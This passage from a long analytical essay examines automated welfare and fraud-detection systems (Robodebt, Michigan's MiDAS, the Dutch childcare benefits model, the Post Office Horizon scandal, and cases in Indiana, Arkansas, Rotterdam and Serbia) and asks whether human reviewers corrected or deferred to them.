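Describing Robodebt simply as the replacement of people by a computer is therefore a little misleading. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* dates the scheme from July 2015, a year before the OCI. Colleen Taylor, a DHS officer, also seems to have placed the change in 2015. In February 2017, she told the head of DHS in an email that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in how compliance staff assessed income, as quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

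### July 2016: the online system

DHS released about 1,000 cases into the OCI in July 2016 and began the full rollout in September. It planned roughly 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times as many as officers had completed in a year under the old process.

The software sent the first letter and a reminder. If the recipient did not go online by the deadline, the software averaged their income, calculated the debt, added the 10 per cent penalty and issued the notice. Under the old process, an officer had to consider whether the person had a reasonable excuse before adding the penalty, but under the OCI, DHS charged it to people who might never have received the letter.

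Officers now dealt with exceptions. If a recipient entered earnings outside the range the software would accept, an officer reviewed the entry and either corrected it and returned the case to the online system or assessed it by hand. Officers could ask for payslips, and if the person could not produce them, the tax office's figure generally prevailed. Officers were also supposed to step in when someone denied having worked for a listed employer. They therefore saw mainly people who had replied and disagreed. Debts for people who had not replied, which were the most likely to rest on averaging alone, went out without an officer reviewing them.

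Staff also worked under instructions that limited what they could correct. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. DHS publicly called the worker's claims incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation of some of the claims. Many recipients' records included an instruction for staff to refer the person back to their online account.

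In one of Glenn's cases, an officer did examine the case but still got it wrong. A woman he calls Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but her employer had reported her as working for the whole financial year. Centrelink confirmed her leaving date with the employer in December 2010. In November 2016 a compliance officer nevertheless decided she had worked all year, and a debt collector demanded A$5,874.53. Another reassessment in January 2017 reduced the debt to zero. DHS blamed staff error, which may be right, but an officer following the rule the Centrelink worker described could have made the same mistake.

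About 20 per cent of the people DHS contacted under the OCI turned out to have no debt, which was within the range for officers' reviews between 2007 and 2010. Glenn concluded that the OCI was no more prone to error than the old process on this measure. The comparison is weak because, among the other 80 per cent, many people under the OCI had not replied, while under the old process an officer had tried to establish most people's fortnightly earnings.

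DHS had also checked the higher-risk cases first, so the cases left for the OCI were less likely to be overpayments. A sound check should therefore have cleared more people than before. Glenn acknowledged in a footnote that the later cases might include more discrepancies that were not debts, and he urged DHS to test a large sample. DHS told him it had never estimated how many debts were too high or too low.

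### Staff came back in 2017, but averaging continued

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that DHS paused the OCI in January 2017, after public criticism, and resumed it after Glenn's report in April. Under the revised system, an officer took over if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had complicated income, or had neither payslips nor bank statements. DHS sent its initial letters to recipients by registered post and said it would try to phone people who had not completed the review. It also stopped automatically adding the penalty for people who responded and gave a personal reason for misstating their income.

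This probably prevented many false debts, because an officer could replace the averaged figures for anyone who could tell her what they had earned and when. But she could not drop a debt for lack of fortnightly figures. If the person did not reply or gave incomplete figures, DHS still averaged the remaining income.

Glenn recommended that DHS use its legal powers to get records from employers or banks when people had genuinely tried and failed to get them, or when it was unreasonable to expect them to try. He also recommended that DHS explain averaging better and reassess the risk of recovering too much, but not that it stop averaging. Two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on his recommendations, but an agency could follow most of them and still send an averaged debt to someone who had never opened the letter.

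Adding staff did not always add expertise. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that DHS hired short-term employees who lacked the knowledge to deal with the enquiries. It also reports evidence that Centrelink refused to review some debts unless the person supplied payslips or bank statements. These people had to find proof of their income themselves, a problem that officers used to solve by writing to the employer.

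Staff sometimes could not stop a debt from being collected. A Senate committee report reproduced in *Robodebt* (2022) describes a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment while a tribunal reviewed her debt. Centrelink had recorded on her file that recovery should pause. When her advocate complained, staff replied that a computer was making the calls and that they could not override it. They could only reduce the amount she had to repay.

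The Conversation reports that after DHS stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, compliance staff had to seek "additional proof" before deciding that someone owed a debt. This partly restored the step that officers had lost in July 2015.

### Michigan: nearly two years of automatic findings

Before MiDAS, UIA employees decided whether a mismatch between wages and claims amounted to fraud. The agency cut roughly 400 jobs, about a third of its workforce, around the time it introduced the system. Unemployment was falling, so the agency would probably have cut some of those jobs anyway, and the number alone does not show how many people had worked on fraud.

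From October 2013, MiDAS could take a case from the first mismatch to the penalty. It flagged the claimant, sent a questionnaire, and issued a finding of fraud if the reply was late or contained certain answers. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the system's conclusions. But employees had some part in many findings from the same period, so the state could later compare those findings with the ones MiDAS made alone.

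The UIA ended auto-adjudication in August 2015. A spokesman quoted in Michigan Public's *State review* said trained staff now investigated and decided all fraud cases, and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The legislature later passed a bill to write the change into law.

### How many findings were wrong

The agency started with the automatic findings, re-examining 22,427 of them in 2016 and overturning 20,965, which is the source of the 93 per cent error rate. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, then pressed the state to review the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published that May, gave the first results for cases in which employees had some part.

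| Findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by MiDAS alone (reviewed in 2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93.5% |
| Some staff involvement (reviewed by May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The May figures covered about half of the roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement. If the agency had started with the easier cases, the rate for the rest could have been different.

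The figures do not establish that human involvement halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to staff or to MiDAS at random. Staff may have more often handled cases in which the claimant or employer had replied, and so had more evidence to begin with.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that findings backed by weekly payroll records are wrong 20 per cent of the time and findings without them 95 per cent of the time, whoever makes the decision. If 97 of every 100 automatic cases lack the records, but only 37 of every 100 staff cases do, about 93 per cent of the automatic findings and 48 per cent of the staff findings will be wrong. These rates almost match Michigan's, even though staff involvement has no effect on accuracy in the example.

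The staff probably made some difference, since they could at least pick up the phone or read a letter. But the agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could cover anything from a full investigation to a minor step in processing the file.

The reasons for the reversals help explain why staff failed. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged wages over the whole quarter. These roughly 4,950 cases made up about a third of all the staff-involved findings it had reviewed by May. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this averaging, so the agency reversed the findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some of these claimants may therefore have been overpaid, but the agency lacked adequate proof when it accused them of fraud.

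In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant during the review and learned something new. Information that arrived after the original decision accounted for 7.5 per cent. In 5 per cent, there had been no overpayment, which an employee could have discovered before considering fraud.

The agency finished the review in August 2017, and its final totals divided the cases differently. It counted 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone, of which 85 per cent were wrong, and 22,589 with some human involvement, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The change in the groups' sizes is another reason not to put much weight on the exact gap between their error rates. Still, Michigan had wrongly found fraud in nearly 10,000 cases in which an employee had taken some part.

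## The Dutch tax office and the Post Office: officers who stayed and deferred

The Dutch tax office and the Post Office kept people in the process, whereas DHS and the UIA had removed them. Dutch officials handled every file that the risk classification model selected. In Britain an auditor, a contract manager, an investigator and a lawyer could all examine a Horizon shortfall before it reached a criminal court. Any of them could have questioned the case, but they usually passed it on.

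One explanation is that the officials trusted the computer. Another is that they applied harsh rules to people they already presumed guilty, and the computer only supplied the cases. The difference matters because training officials to doubt software would not have changed a rule that turned a €180 gap into a €9,000 debt.

### How the Dutch model chose a file

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The model compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with past correct and incorrect applications and produced a score between 0 and 1. It used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider.

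One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax office said it had used this since 2013, though the surviving records confirm it only from March 2016 to October 2018. The model treated people with dual nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The director of the benefits department said that being a foreigner raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own.

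A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, so nationality can matter when an official checks a claim. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and gave foreigners a higher score whether or not they were entitled to the benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The office removed the nationality indicator in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

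Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), which accompanied its report *Xenophobic Machines*, described discrimination as central to the model's design from the start. Removing the nationality indicator alone would not have made the selection fair. A later government analysis found that an indicator based on the age of a person's citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect. People born in the Netherlands normally get this number at birth, while immigrants get it after they arrive.

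Accounts differ on how many files reached staff. One employee said that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers each month, while the office told the National Ombudsman that staff checked nearly all applications scoring above 0.8 and some scoring below it. For childcare benefit, 26,054 applications went to staff over 80 months, or about 326 a month, so 100 can't have been the usual number throughout.

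### What the caseworker did with it

The caseworker did not know what had raised the score, so she could not test the suspicion directly, for example by asking why the journey to the nursery was so long. Instead, she had to check the whole application against the legal requirements, usually by asking the parents for documents. If the application was new, the family received nothing until she finished.

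The benefits agency, by then separate from the tax office, reviewed this work in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Caseworkers had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the selected cases. They could cut a benefit because the parents had not sent the right papers, so this rate may not mean that the model was good at finding errors.

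The agency's sample included 100 childcare cases in which the office had stopped the benefit after the model selected the file. Caseworkers asked for documents in 92 of them and received a complete reply in two. In 88 they received an incomplete reply or none, but they sent a reminder in only six. The law required the office to send a reminder and wait a further period before stopping a benefit. In some procedures, staff stopped the payment on the same day they sent the reminder.

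A parent who doesn't reply may have something to hide, but she may also have moved house or not understood the letter. If the office used such cases as examples of incorrect applications when it retrained the model, it would have taught the model to find people who don't answer letters.

The agency also compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 selected under an older rule, which picked out people who received large benefits.

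| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Caseworker then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Caseworker phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Office accepted an objection or request for revision | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
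| Caseworker marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

In most respects, caseworkers treated the model's cases no more harshly than the others, which suggests that they were not deferring to the model in particular. They phoned slightly more often in these cases and sent more reminders, though still far too few. The office accepted well over half of the objections and requests for revision in both groups, so many of the original decisions were wrong regardless of how the file had been selected.

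The future checks are an exception. Where the benefit had stopped, caseworkers marked 91 of 100 parents selected by the model, compared with 51 of 100 in the comparison group. The guidelines left this to caseworkers' judgment, so a high score may have made them more suspicious. The mark seldom led to another request for documents, but it sent every later application or change to a caseworker.

The study has limits. Agency staff collected the data, although two outside professors checked the method and results. The staff recorded what caseworkers had done without judging whether their decisions were right, and chose equal numbers of files with different outcomes, so the sample does not give error rates for all cases. The study also compares the model with another selection rule rather than with a colleague's recommendation.

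A rule could also replace judgment about a parent's honesty. According to the agency's figures, staff gave 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases, or about 12 per cent, a label for "intent or gross negligence". In some periods they applied it automatically to debts above a certain amount. All-or-nothing recovery made debts large, and the rule then treated a large debt as evidence of bad intent. The office could refuse a personal repayment plan to anyone with the label.

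### CAF: stopping a whole group first

CAF, the facilitator team set up after the Bulgarian fraud, usually started with a report about a childcare agency and did not need the model to find its cases. The report might come from the police, a local health service or another part of the tax office. It might concern hours that didn't add up or several parents' accounts being used from one internet address.

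Staff then extracted data on all the parents linked to the agency, including their nationality, income and children. They summarized the data in a "quick-scan", and participants in a fortnightly meeting decided what to do next. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the participants had no fixed policy and relied mainly on their own expertise and experience. CAF staff sometimes looked up the model's scores, but only to add information to a report they already had.

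In 2014, before checking individual claims, the office stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The parents then had to prove that they were entitled to the money. *Ongekend onrecht*, the parliamentary committee's report, records testimony that officials assumed about 80 per cent of parents in such groups were committing fraud. Even if that had been correct, stopping payments to 200 families would have cut off about 40 honest ones.

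According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, a nursery in Almere complained that half its parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin.

CAF staff could also extend a suspicion from a few people to everyone of the same nationality. In one 2014 case, the initial report concerned false deductions in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. The benefits department responded by extracting data on every benefit applicant of Ghanaian nationality, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. Its own quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax office later said that it had not investigated this group further and that the search had been disproportionate.

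In another case, two identity numbers from an old fraud investigation had become active again. Staff extracted data on 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit, classed 246 of them as risky, and decided to write to them.

Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published odds ratios that compare the selection of people of foreign descent with that of other recipients. For 2014 the ratio was 8.39 for the risk model, 5.60 for the large-benefit rule and 16.10 for CAF. Because these ratios compare odds rather than probabilities, 16.10 means that if CAF had investigated 1 per cent of the other recipients, it would have investigated about 14 per cent of those of foreign descent. For the model, the equivalent figure would be about 8 per cent.

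CAF selected whole groups of clients, so a few agencies with many immigrant parents could greatly raise its ratio. Given these figures, it is still hard to blame the algorithm for most of the unequal treatment, because people chose the CAF cases.

### The Post Office: from the branch safe to a criminal charge

A Post Office auditor usually arrived unannounced and counted the cash and stock herself, but compared her count with the same Horizon balance. She reported a serious shortage to a contract manager, who could suspend the subpostmaster at once. The main contract, from 1994, made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error" and for losses caused by their assistants. In practice, managers demanded repayment of shortfalls whose cause nobody had established. Mr Justice Fraser ruled in March 2019 that the contract did not make subpostmasters automatically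 liable for such shortfalls.

If the Post Office suspected a crime, an investigator interviewed the subpostmaster under caution. Sir Wyn Williams, quoted by RTÉ, described these interviews as "troubling at best and harrowing at worst". The investigator then reported to lawyers, who advised on charges. These lawyers worked for Royal Mail's legal department until 2012 and afterwards for the Post Office itself, which also used outside firms. The organisation that claimed to have lost the money therefore investigated and prosecuted the suspect.

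| Person | What they took as given | What Fujitsu could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Horizon's expected balance was correct | The entries behind that balance |
| Contract manager | The shortfall was a real loss and the subpostmaster owed it | Any known fault that could explain the shortfall |
| Investigator | Someone in the branch had taken or lost the money | Full audit data, including entries the software had generated |
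| Prosecuting lawyer | The investigator had proved a loss | Error records and details of remote access, which the defence needed too |

The Post Office had a formal procedure for requesting audit data from Fujitsu, though auditors could not just phone a Fujitsu engineer. The contract allowed a limited number of requests a year, and the Post Office had to pay for any more. Investigators often used cheaper management reports instead.

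A case from Lepton, West Yorkshire, shows why the fuller data mattered. In October 2012 the ordinary records appeared to show that the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He denied it. A Post Office analyst obtained more detailed data from Fujitsu, which showed that Horizon had generated the reversal automatically after a communication failure. An investigator who relied on the ordinary records would have concluded that the subpostmaster was lying.

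Later checks did little to stop a weak accusation against Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire. An audit in 2006 found a shortage of about £36,000. The investigator reported that he had found no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with it. She had signed accounts that overstated her cash, so she pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. One of its lawyers had insisted that the Post Office would not accept a plea that blamed the computer.

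The Court of Appeal decided her appeal and 41 others in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office* (2021). The Post Office had often obtained no audit data, and in the cases that depended on Horizon it had not proved that any money was missing. It had reversed the burden of proof by leaving the accused to show that no loss had occurred. New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021) reports that the court quashed 39 of the 42 convictions and called the failures of investigation and disclosure "egregious". The court upheld the other three because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions.

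Investigators could have done better without knowing about any particular bug. Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* suggests that they should consider whether computer data are reliable whenever a suspect disputes the data, or cannot explain the data but denies dishonesty. Most of the subpostmasters who insisted they had taken nothing would have met that test.

### Do officials follow algorithms more readily than people?

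Psychologists call the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice *automation bias*. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other information that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would lead more people to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from an expert.

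| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the human expert? | Followed advice more when it matched an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence of this | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence of this | Yes, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence of this | No evidence of this |

The second and third experiments repeated the comparison between algorithm and expert, with the same result. The finding about stereotypes did not recur among the civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which had become a national scandal shortly before, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

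A later experiment on Dutch police officers had broadly similar results, though it was not a direct replication. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found that officers trusted and followed a mock policing system's recommendations when these matched their own judgment. Explanations of the recommendations did not increase their trust.

These results do not show that officials resist bad advice well, since people who follow a computer and an expert equally often may follow both too much. Participants also had contrary information in front of them and no manager waiting for the file. But Dutch caseworkers did not have the reasons for a score, so they could not challenge them, and Post Office investigators often had no audit data.

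Officials may also follow a system they don't especially trust. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that they may lack the time, context or skills to do more than "rubber stamp" its output, and that following the computer can reduce their responsibility. An investigator who accepted Horizon's figure did not have to defend her own judgment about whether the money was missing.

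### Trust in the machine, or a presumption of guilt?

For the Netherlands, the evidence favours harsh rules and a presumption of guilt as the explanation. Caseworkers treated cases selected by the model much as they treated those selected by the older rule, and CAF stopped payments to whole groups based on human reports. The parliamentary inquiry's February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias. It also found that officials had confused the risk of a mistaken application with the risk of a fraudulent one. People looking for fraudsters could therefore receive a score meant to find errors.

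The extra marking for future checks suggests that caseworkers took the model's scores seriously, which is some evidence on the other side. But the agency's study found only about 5,500 officially recognised victims among the more than 80,000 people the model had selected for childcare or rent benefit checks. The total number of recognised victims is far higher, so most of them came to the office's attention in some other way.

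Trust in the computer system explains more at the Post Office. Without Horizon's figure there would often have been no loss to investigate, and several investigators told the public inquiry that they had believed the system was reliable. One of them, Stephen Bradshaw, signed a witness statement in 2012 expressing the Post Office's "absolute confidence" in Horizon. He told the inquiry that lawyers had written those words and that he was not technically minded. The statement is therefore better evidence of the Post Office's official position than of a belief he had formed by checking.

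But trust in Horizon does not explain everything the Post Office did. It charged Hamilton with theft after its own investigator had found no evidence of it, and a lawyer tried to stop her from blaming Horizon. Gary Thomas, the investigator with the bonus objectives, later described subpostmasters in an email as "all crooks". The inquiry also heard that prosecution witnesses changed their statements at the Post Office's prompting and that lawyers hid evidence that would have made prosecutions unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*.

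It is still unclear how far this applied to each person in the chain. Williams left his findings on blame to a later volume, which was not expected before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026). As of May 2026, police had 53 people of interest and had interviewed 13 of them under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

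An auditor who had never heard of bugs in Horizon could honestly have believed the balance it reported. The lawyers had less excuse, because even a reliable accounting system cannot show whether anyone took the money or who did.

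## Nominal caseworker review in Indiana, Arkansas, Rotterdam and Serbia

Dutch caseworkers and Post Office investigators could have looked further into a case than they did. In four other welfare systems, the authorities kept staff in the process but changed their jobs so that looking further became difficult or made no difference. Indiana divided each family's case among workers who handled one task at a time. Arkansas had nurses fill in a questionnaire while software set the hours of care. Rotterdam, the only one of the four to use machine learning, fed caseworkers' notes into a model that chose whom to investigate. Serbia sends social workers alerts based on records they can't correct.

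### Indiana: nobody responsible for the whole case

In December 2006 Indiana hired IBM to modernize how it decided who could receive food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The ten-year contract was worth US$1.3 billion, according to the Indiana Supreme Court (2019).

Until then, a caseworker in the local office had been responsible for a family's case. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes what replaced this arrangement. About 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's main subcontractor. Applicants applied online or through a call centre and sent their documents to a central processing site, where staff scanned and attached them to a file. The software then put the next task in a queue for whichever worker was free. That worker might never have seen the file before and would probably not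 see it again.

If a document was missing, the state could refuse the application for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". It gave the same reason whether the applicant had ignored a request, faxed an illegible page or sent a document that staff misfiled. A caseworker who knew the family might have remembered receiving the document, or could have phoned for another copy.

Small error rates could harm many applicants under this arrangement. If an application needs ten documents and staff lose or misfile 2 per cent of all documents, the chance that all ten reach the file is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. About 18 per cent of applicants who sent everything would therefore appear not to have cooperated.

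Eubanks describes the case of Omega Young, who missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with cancer. She had phoned to explain, but the state ended her coverage for failure to cooperate. She died in March 2009, and the next day she won her appeal.

Indiana refused more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54 per cent more than in the previous three years. That total includes people who did not qualify, as well as refusals made before the new system began operating in a dozen counties in October 2007. The combined error rate for food stamps is more informative. Eubanks reports that it rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent between 2006 and 2008, and that the state was wrongly refusing 12.2 per cent of applicants by the end of that period.

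The contract also rewarded speed. A worker could meet a deadline by refusing an incomplete application and advising the person to apply again, whereas looking for the missing page kept the case open.

The state cancelled the contract in October 2009 and brought back more face-to-face help. The state and IBM then sued each other. In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, refused to award the state the US$125 million it wanted and ruled that it owed IBM a total of US$52 million. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he wrote, according to Law360 (2012).

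Higher courts took a different view of IBM's performance. Chief Judge Nancy Vaidik, quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*, wrote that "the heart of this contract was to provide services to the poor", and that IBM's poor work went to the essence of the contract. The state Supreme Court held in 2016 that IBM's breaches, taken together, were material, according to Justia's *State v. Int'l Bus. Machines Corp*. In 2017 a second trial judge set the state's damages at US$128 million. Barnes & Thornburg's *State of Indiana awarded $128 million in IBM case* (2017) says the state owed IBM around US$50 million in unpaid fees and equipment charges, which left IBM owing about US$78 million before interest. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the trial court's award in 2019.

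This litigation concerned the contract, so the damages went to the state rather than to people it had wrongly refused. In a separate class action brought by applicants, *Perdue v. Gargano*, the state Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the refusal notices were unconstitutional because they did not adequately explain why applicants had been refused. But the court allowed the state to keep refusing food stamps for failure to cooperate, and held that a disabled applicant's right to reasonable help did not necessarily include a caseworker.

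### Arkansas: the nurse who could not change the hours

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for home care for people who might otherwise need a nursing home. Before 2016, a nurse visited and assessed each person, then used her own judgment to set the weekly hours of care. Under the new system, the nurse still visited and asked the questions, but software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours.

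*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, by Colin Lecher (The Verge, 2018), describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. She had been receiving 56 hours of help a week. After a new assessment she got 32, although her condition had not improved.

The state had a reasonable argument for using a formula. Different nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs, and officials considered the old decisions too subjective. A formula gives the same hours for the same answers, but if it contains a mistake, it repeats that mistake every time.

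According to Lecher, one such mistake was that the software did not code cerebral palsy properly, so it miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, usually giving them too few. A nurse could correctly record that a person had cerebral palsy and could not get out of bed alone, and the software would still produce the wrong number. She was well placed to notice that the hours were too low, but she could not see the code and no longer had the authority to add hours. The error emerged only when lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in court.

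Bradley Ledgerwood, for whom the main state case is named, also has cerebral palsy, according to an order by the federal judge D.P. Marshall in a related case. He and other people with severe physical disabilities alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. A county court temporarily blocked the new rule, and the state Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 the county judge, Wendell Griffen, struck the rule down because the human services department had not given the public proper notice.

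The plaintiffs therefore won on procedure. The courts did not decide whether software may set a person's hours of care or how accurate it must be, and the department could adopt another system after giving proper notice.

### Rotterdam: caseworkers' notes as evidence of risk

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam received welfare payments. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to rank them by the risk that they were receiving money unlawfully, and called in people with high scores for investigation. Like the national tax office's model, it only selected people for checks.

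The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person. Some were facts, such as age or the length of the person's last relationship. Others were caseworkers' opinions, such as how well the person could persuade and influence others. Caseworkers had probably written many of these notes to help someone find work, without knowing that they might later affect a fraud score.

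Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's independent audit office, examined the model in *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology", 2021) and warned that the results could be biased even though the model did not use ethnicity. Two members of parliament wrote in questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house, that low literacy could act as an indirect sign of ethnic background and expose some people to more checks.

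Rotterdam said it had examined whether each variable was useful and non-discriminatory. But the government later told the Tweede Kamer that the audit had found the city needed to keep better records of these tests. Without such records, outsiders could not tell how carefully the city had considered a variable before using it.

The trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked Rotterdam's city council to stop profiling people until it was clear whether this could be lawful. The city accepted all the audit office's recommendations and stopped using the model that year. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI* describes a later audit of the city's algorithms, *Kleur bekennen*, as considerably milder.

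The auditors had warned of a risk of bias. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED tested the model. The city had given the journalists the model and its list of variables, and they also obtained its training data. They entered profiles of welfare recipients, changed one characteristic at a time, and recorded how the score changed. They then changed several related characteristics together, because people with children, for instance, also differ from childless people in other ways.

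Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. The journalists also found that, for some comment fields, the model registered only whether a caseworker had written a comment, not its content. Praise therefore had the same effect as criticism and could have raised a client's score.

These tests are good evidence of how the model treated different people, but they can't establish how many of the people it selected had done nothing wrong, or how fairly investigators treated them afterwards. An investigator could find everything in order and close the case, but by then the person had had to hand over bank statements and answer questions. Investigators had no say in who was investigated.

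### Serbia: alerts from records the social worker cannot correct

Since March 2022, Serbia's Social Card register has combined data from the tax office, the interior ministry, the land registry and other bodies on applicants for social assistance, recipients and their relatives. Trifković, Marinković and colleagues (2025), in *A System Adverse to the Poor*, count more than 135 items of data. They work for the A 11 Initiative, a Serbian organisation that gives legal aid to recipients and campaigns for the repeal of the law behind the register.

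The register updates its data once or twice a month. If a recipient's records are inconsistent or suggest that a household has too much income or property, the register sends a notification to the local centre for social work. Red notifications are the most urgent. Article 17 of the Social Card Law requires the notification to include an instruction, such as to check official records or open proceedings. In principle, a social worker then investigates and decides.

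Short deadlines often lead to a decision to stop the payments before anyone has heard from the recipient, according to Trifković and colleagues. Some social workers add a note to postpone action, but the same notification can reappear later.

Some of the data would have looked implausible to anyone who checked it. A man identified as D.B. occasionally collected waste paper and cardboard, and said he had never earned more than 2,000 dinars (about €17) a month from it. The register showed 61,240 dinars for September 2023. To earn that at the prices of the time, he would have had to collect 21.4 tonnes, or 713 kilograms a day. The centre stopped his assistance anyway. When he planned to appeal, it offered him a one-off payment if he did not, and he accepted.

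In another case, a family in Belgrade lost its assistance in May 2024 because the register listed three cars. Two had been scrapped, and their registrations had expired in 2011 and 2013. The father told the centre this. The official who wrote the decision recorded his statement but still counted the cars, at a combined value of more than 600,000 dinars.

Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) provides the best evidence on why social workers let such decisions through. Amnesty interviewed 21 people who had lost assistance, examined the files of five people who were appealing, and spoke to social workers and officials. Because all 21 had lost assistance, the interviews can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they can show what happened when someone pointed out a mistake.

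Jelena, a single mother, had earned 6,000 dinars over three months, but the register showed 150,000. She gave the centre an official record from the state's social insurance register of what she had earned, but still lost her assistance. She said the staff told her they "can't do anything, it's the computer that says it". Most of the recipients described similar conversations.

Some social workers said it was technically impossible to override a notification. Others feared punishment if they used their own judgment, because the ministry could now monitor everything they did in the system. Social workers told Amnesty International that they often deferred to the register even after finding that its data were wrong, partly because they could not change the data. Before the register was introduced, they had known that a very poor family with several cars in its name had probably sold them for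 scrap.

The labour ministry rejected these findings. It said that social workers had full autonomy and that the register only flagged discrepancies. It called the income data "100% accurate" but conceded that other agencies' records could contain errors, which recipients had to correct with those agencies. The law makes the register the authoritative source for the social worker's decision. Even a social worker who is free to decide has little discretion in a case that depends on a wrong figure if she must treat the data as correct.

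The register has been useful. In its first year, the ministry counted 106,838 cases in which it had told existing recipients that they could claim additional support. The register has also saved many applicants from having to collect documents at several offices, and some social workers told A 11 that it had made their work easier.

It is harder to say how many people have wrongly lost assistance. Ministry figures obtained by A 11 give the total number of recipients:

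| Date | Recipients | Change since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2022 | 211,266 | |
| 1 January 2023 | 182,773 | −28,493 |
| 31 December 2023 | 167,160 | −15,613 |
| 1 March 2025 | 152,982 | −14,178 |
| 1 March 2026 | 150,226 | −2,756 |

A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026) says that more than 60,000 people have lost their right to assistance. That matches the fall in the total number of recipients, so it is a net figure. More people may have lost assistance, since others joined in the meantime, but some of those who left had found work, moved away or died. Officials quoted in China-CEE Institute's *Weekly Briefing* (2024) said the number of recipients was already falling slightly before the register began. They also said social workers could now see property anywhere in Serbia, which suggests that some refusals were correct under the rules.

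Still, the number of recipients fell by more than 13 per cent in the first 11 months, which is hard to see as a slight decline continuing. The register probably caused much of that fall, through errors and through strict application of rules that social workers had applied with some discretion. The ministry could estimate how much each contributed by checking a sample of the cases that ended after a notification.

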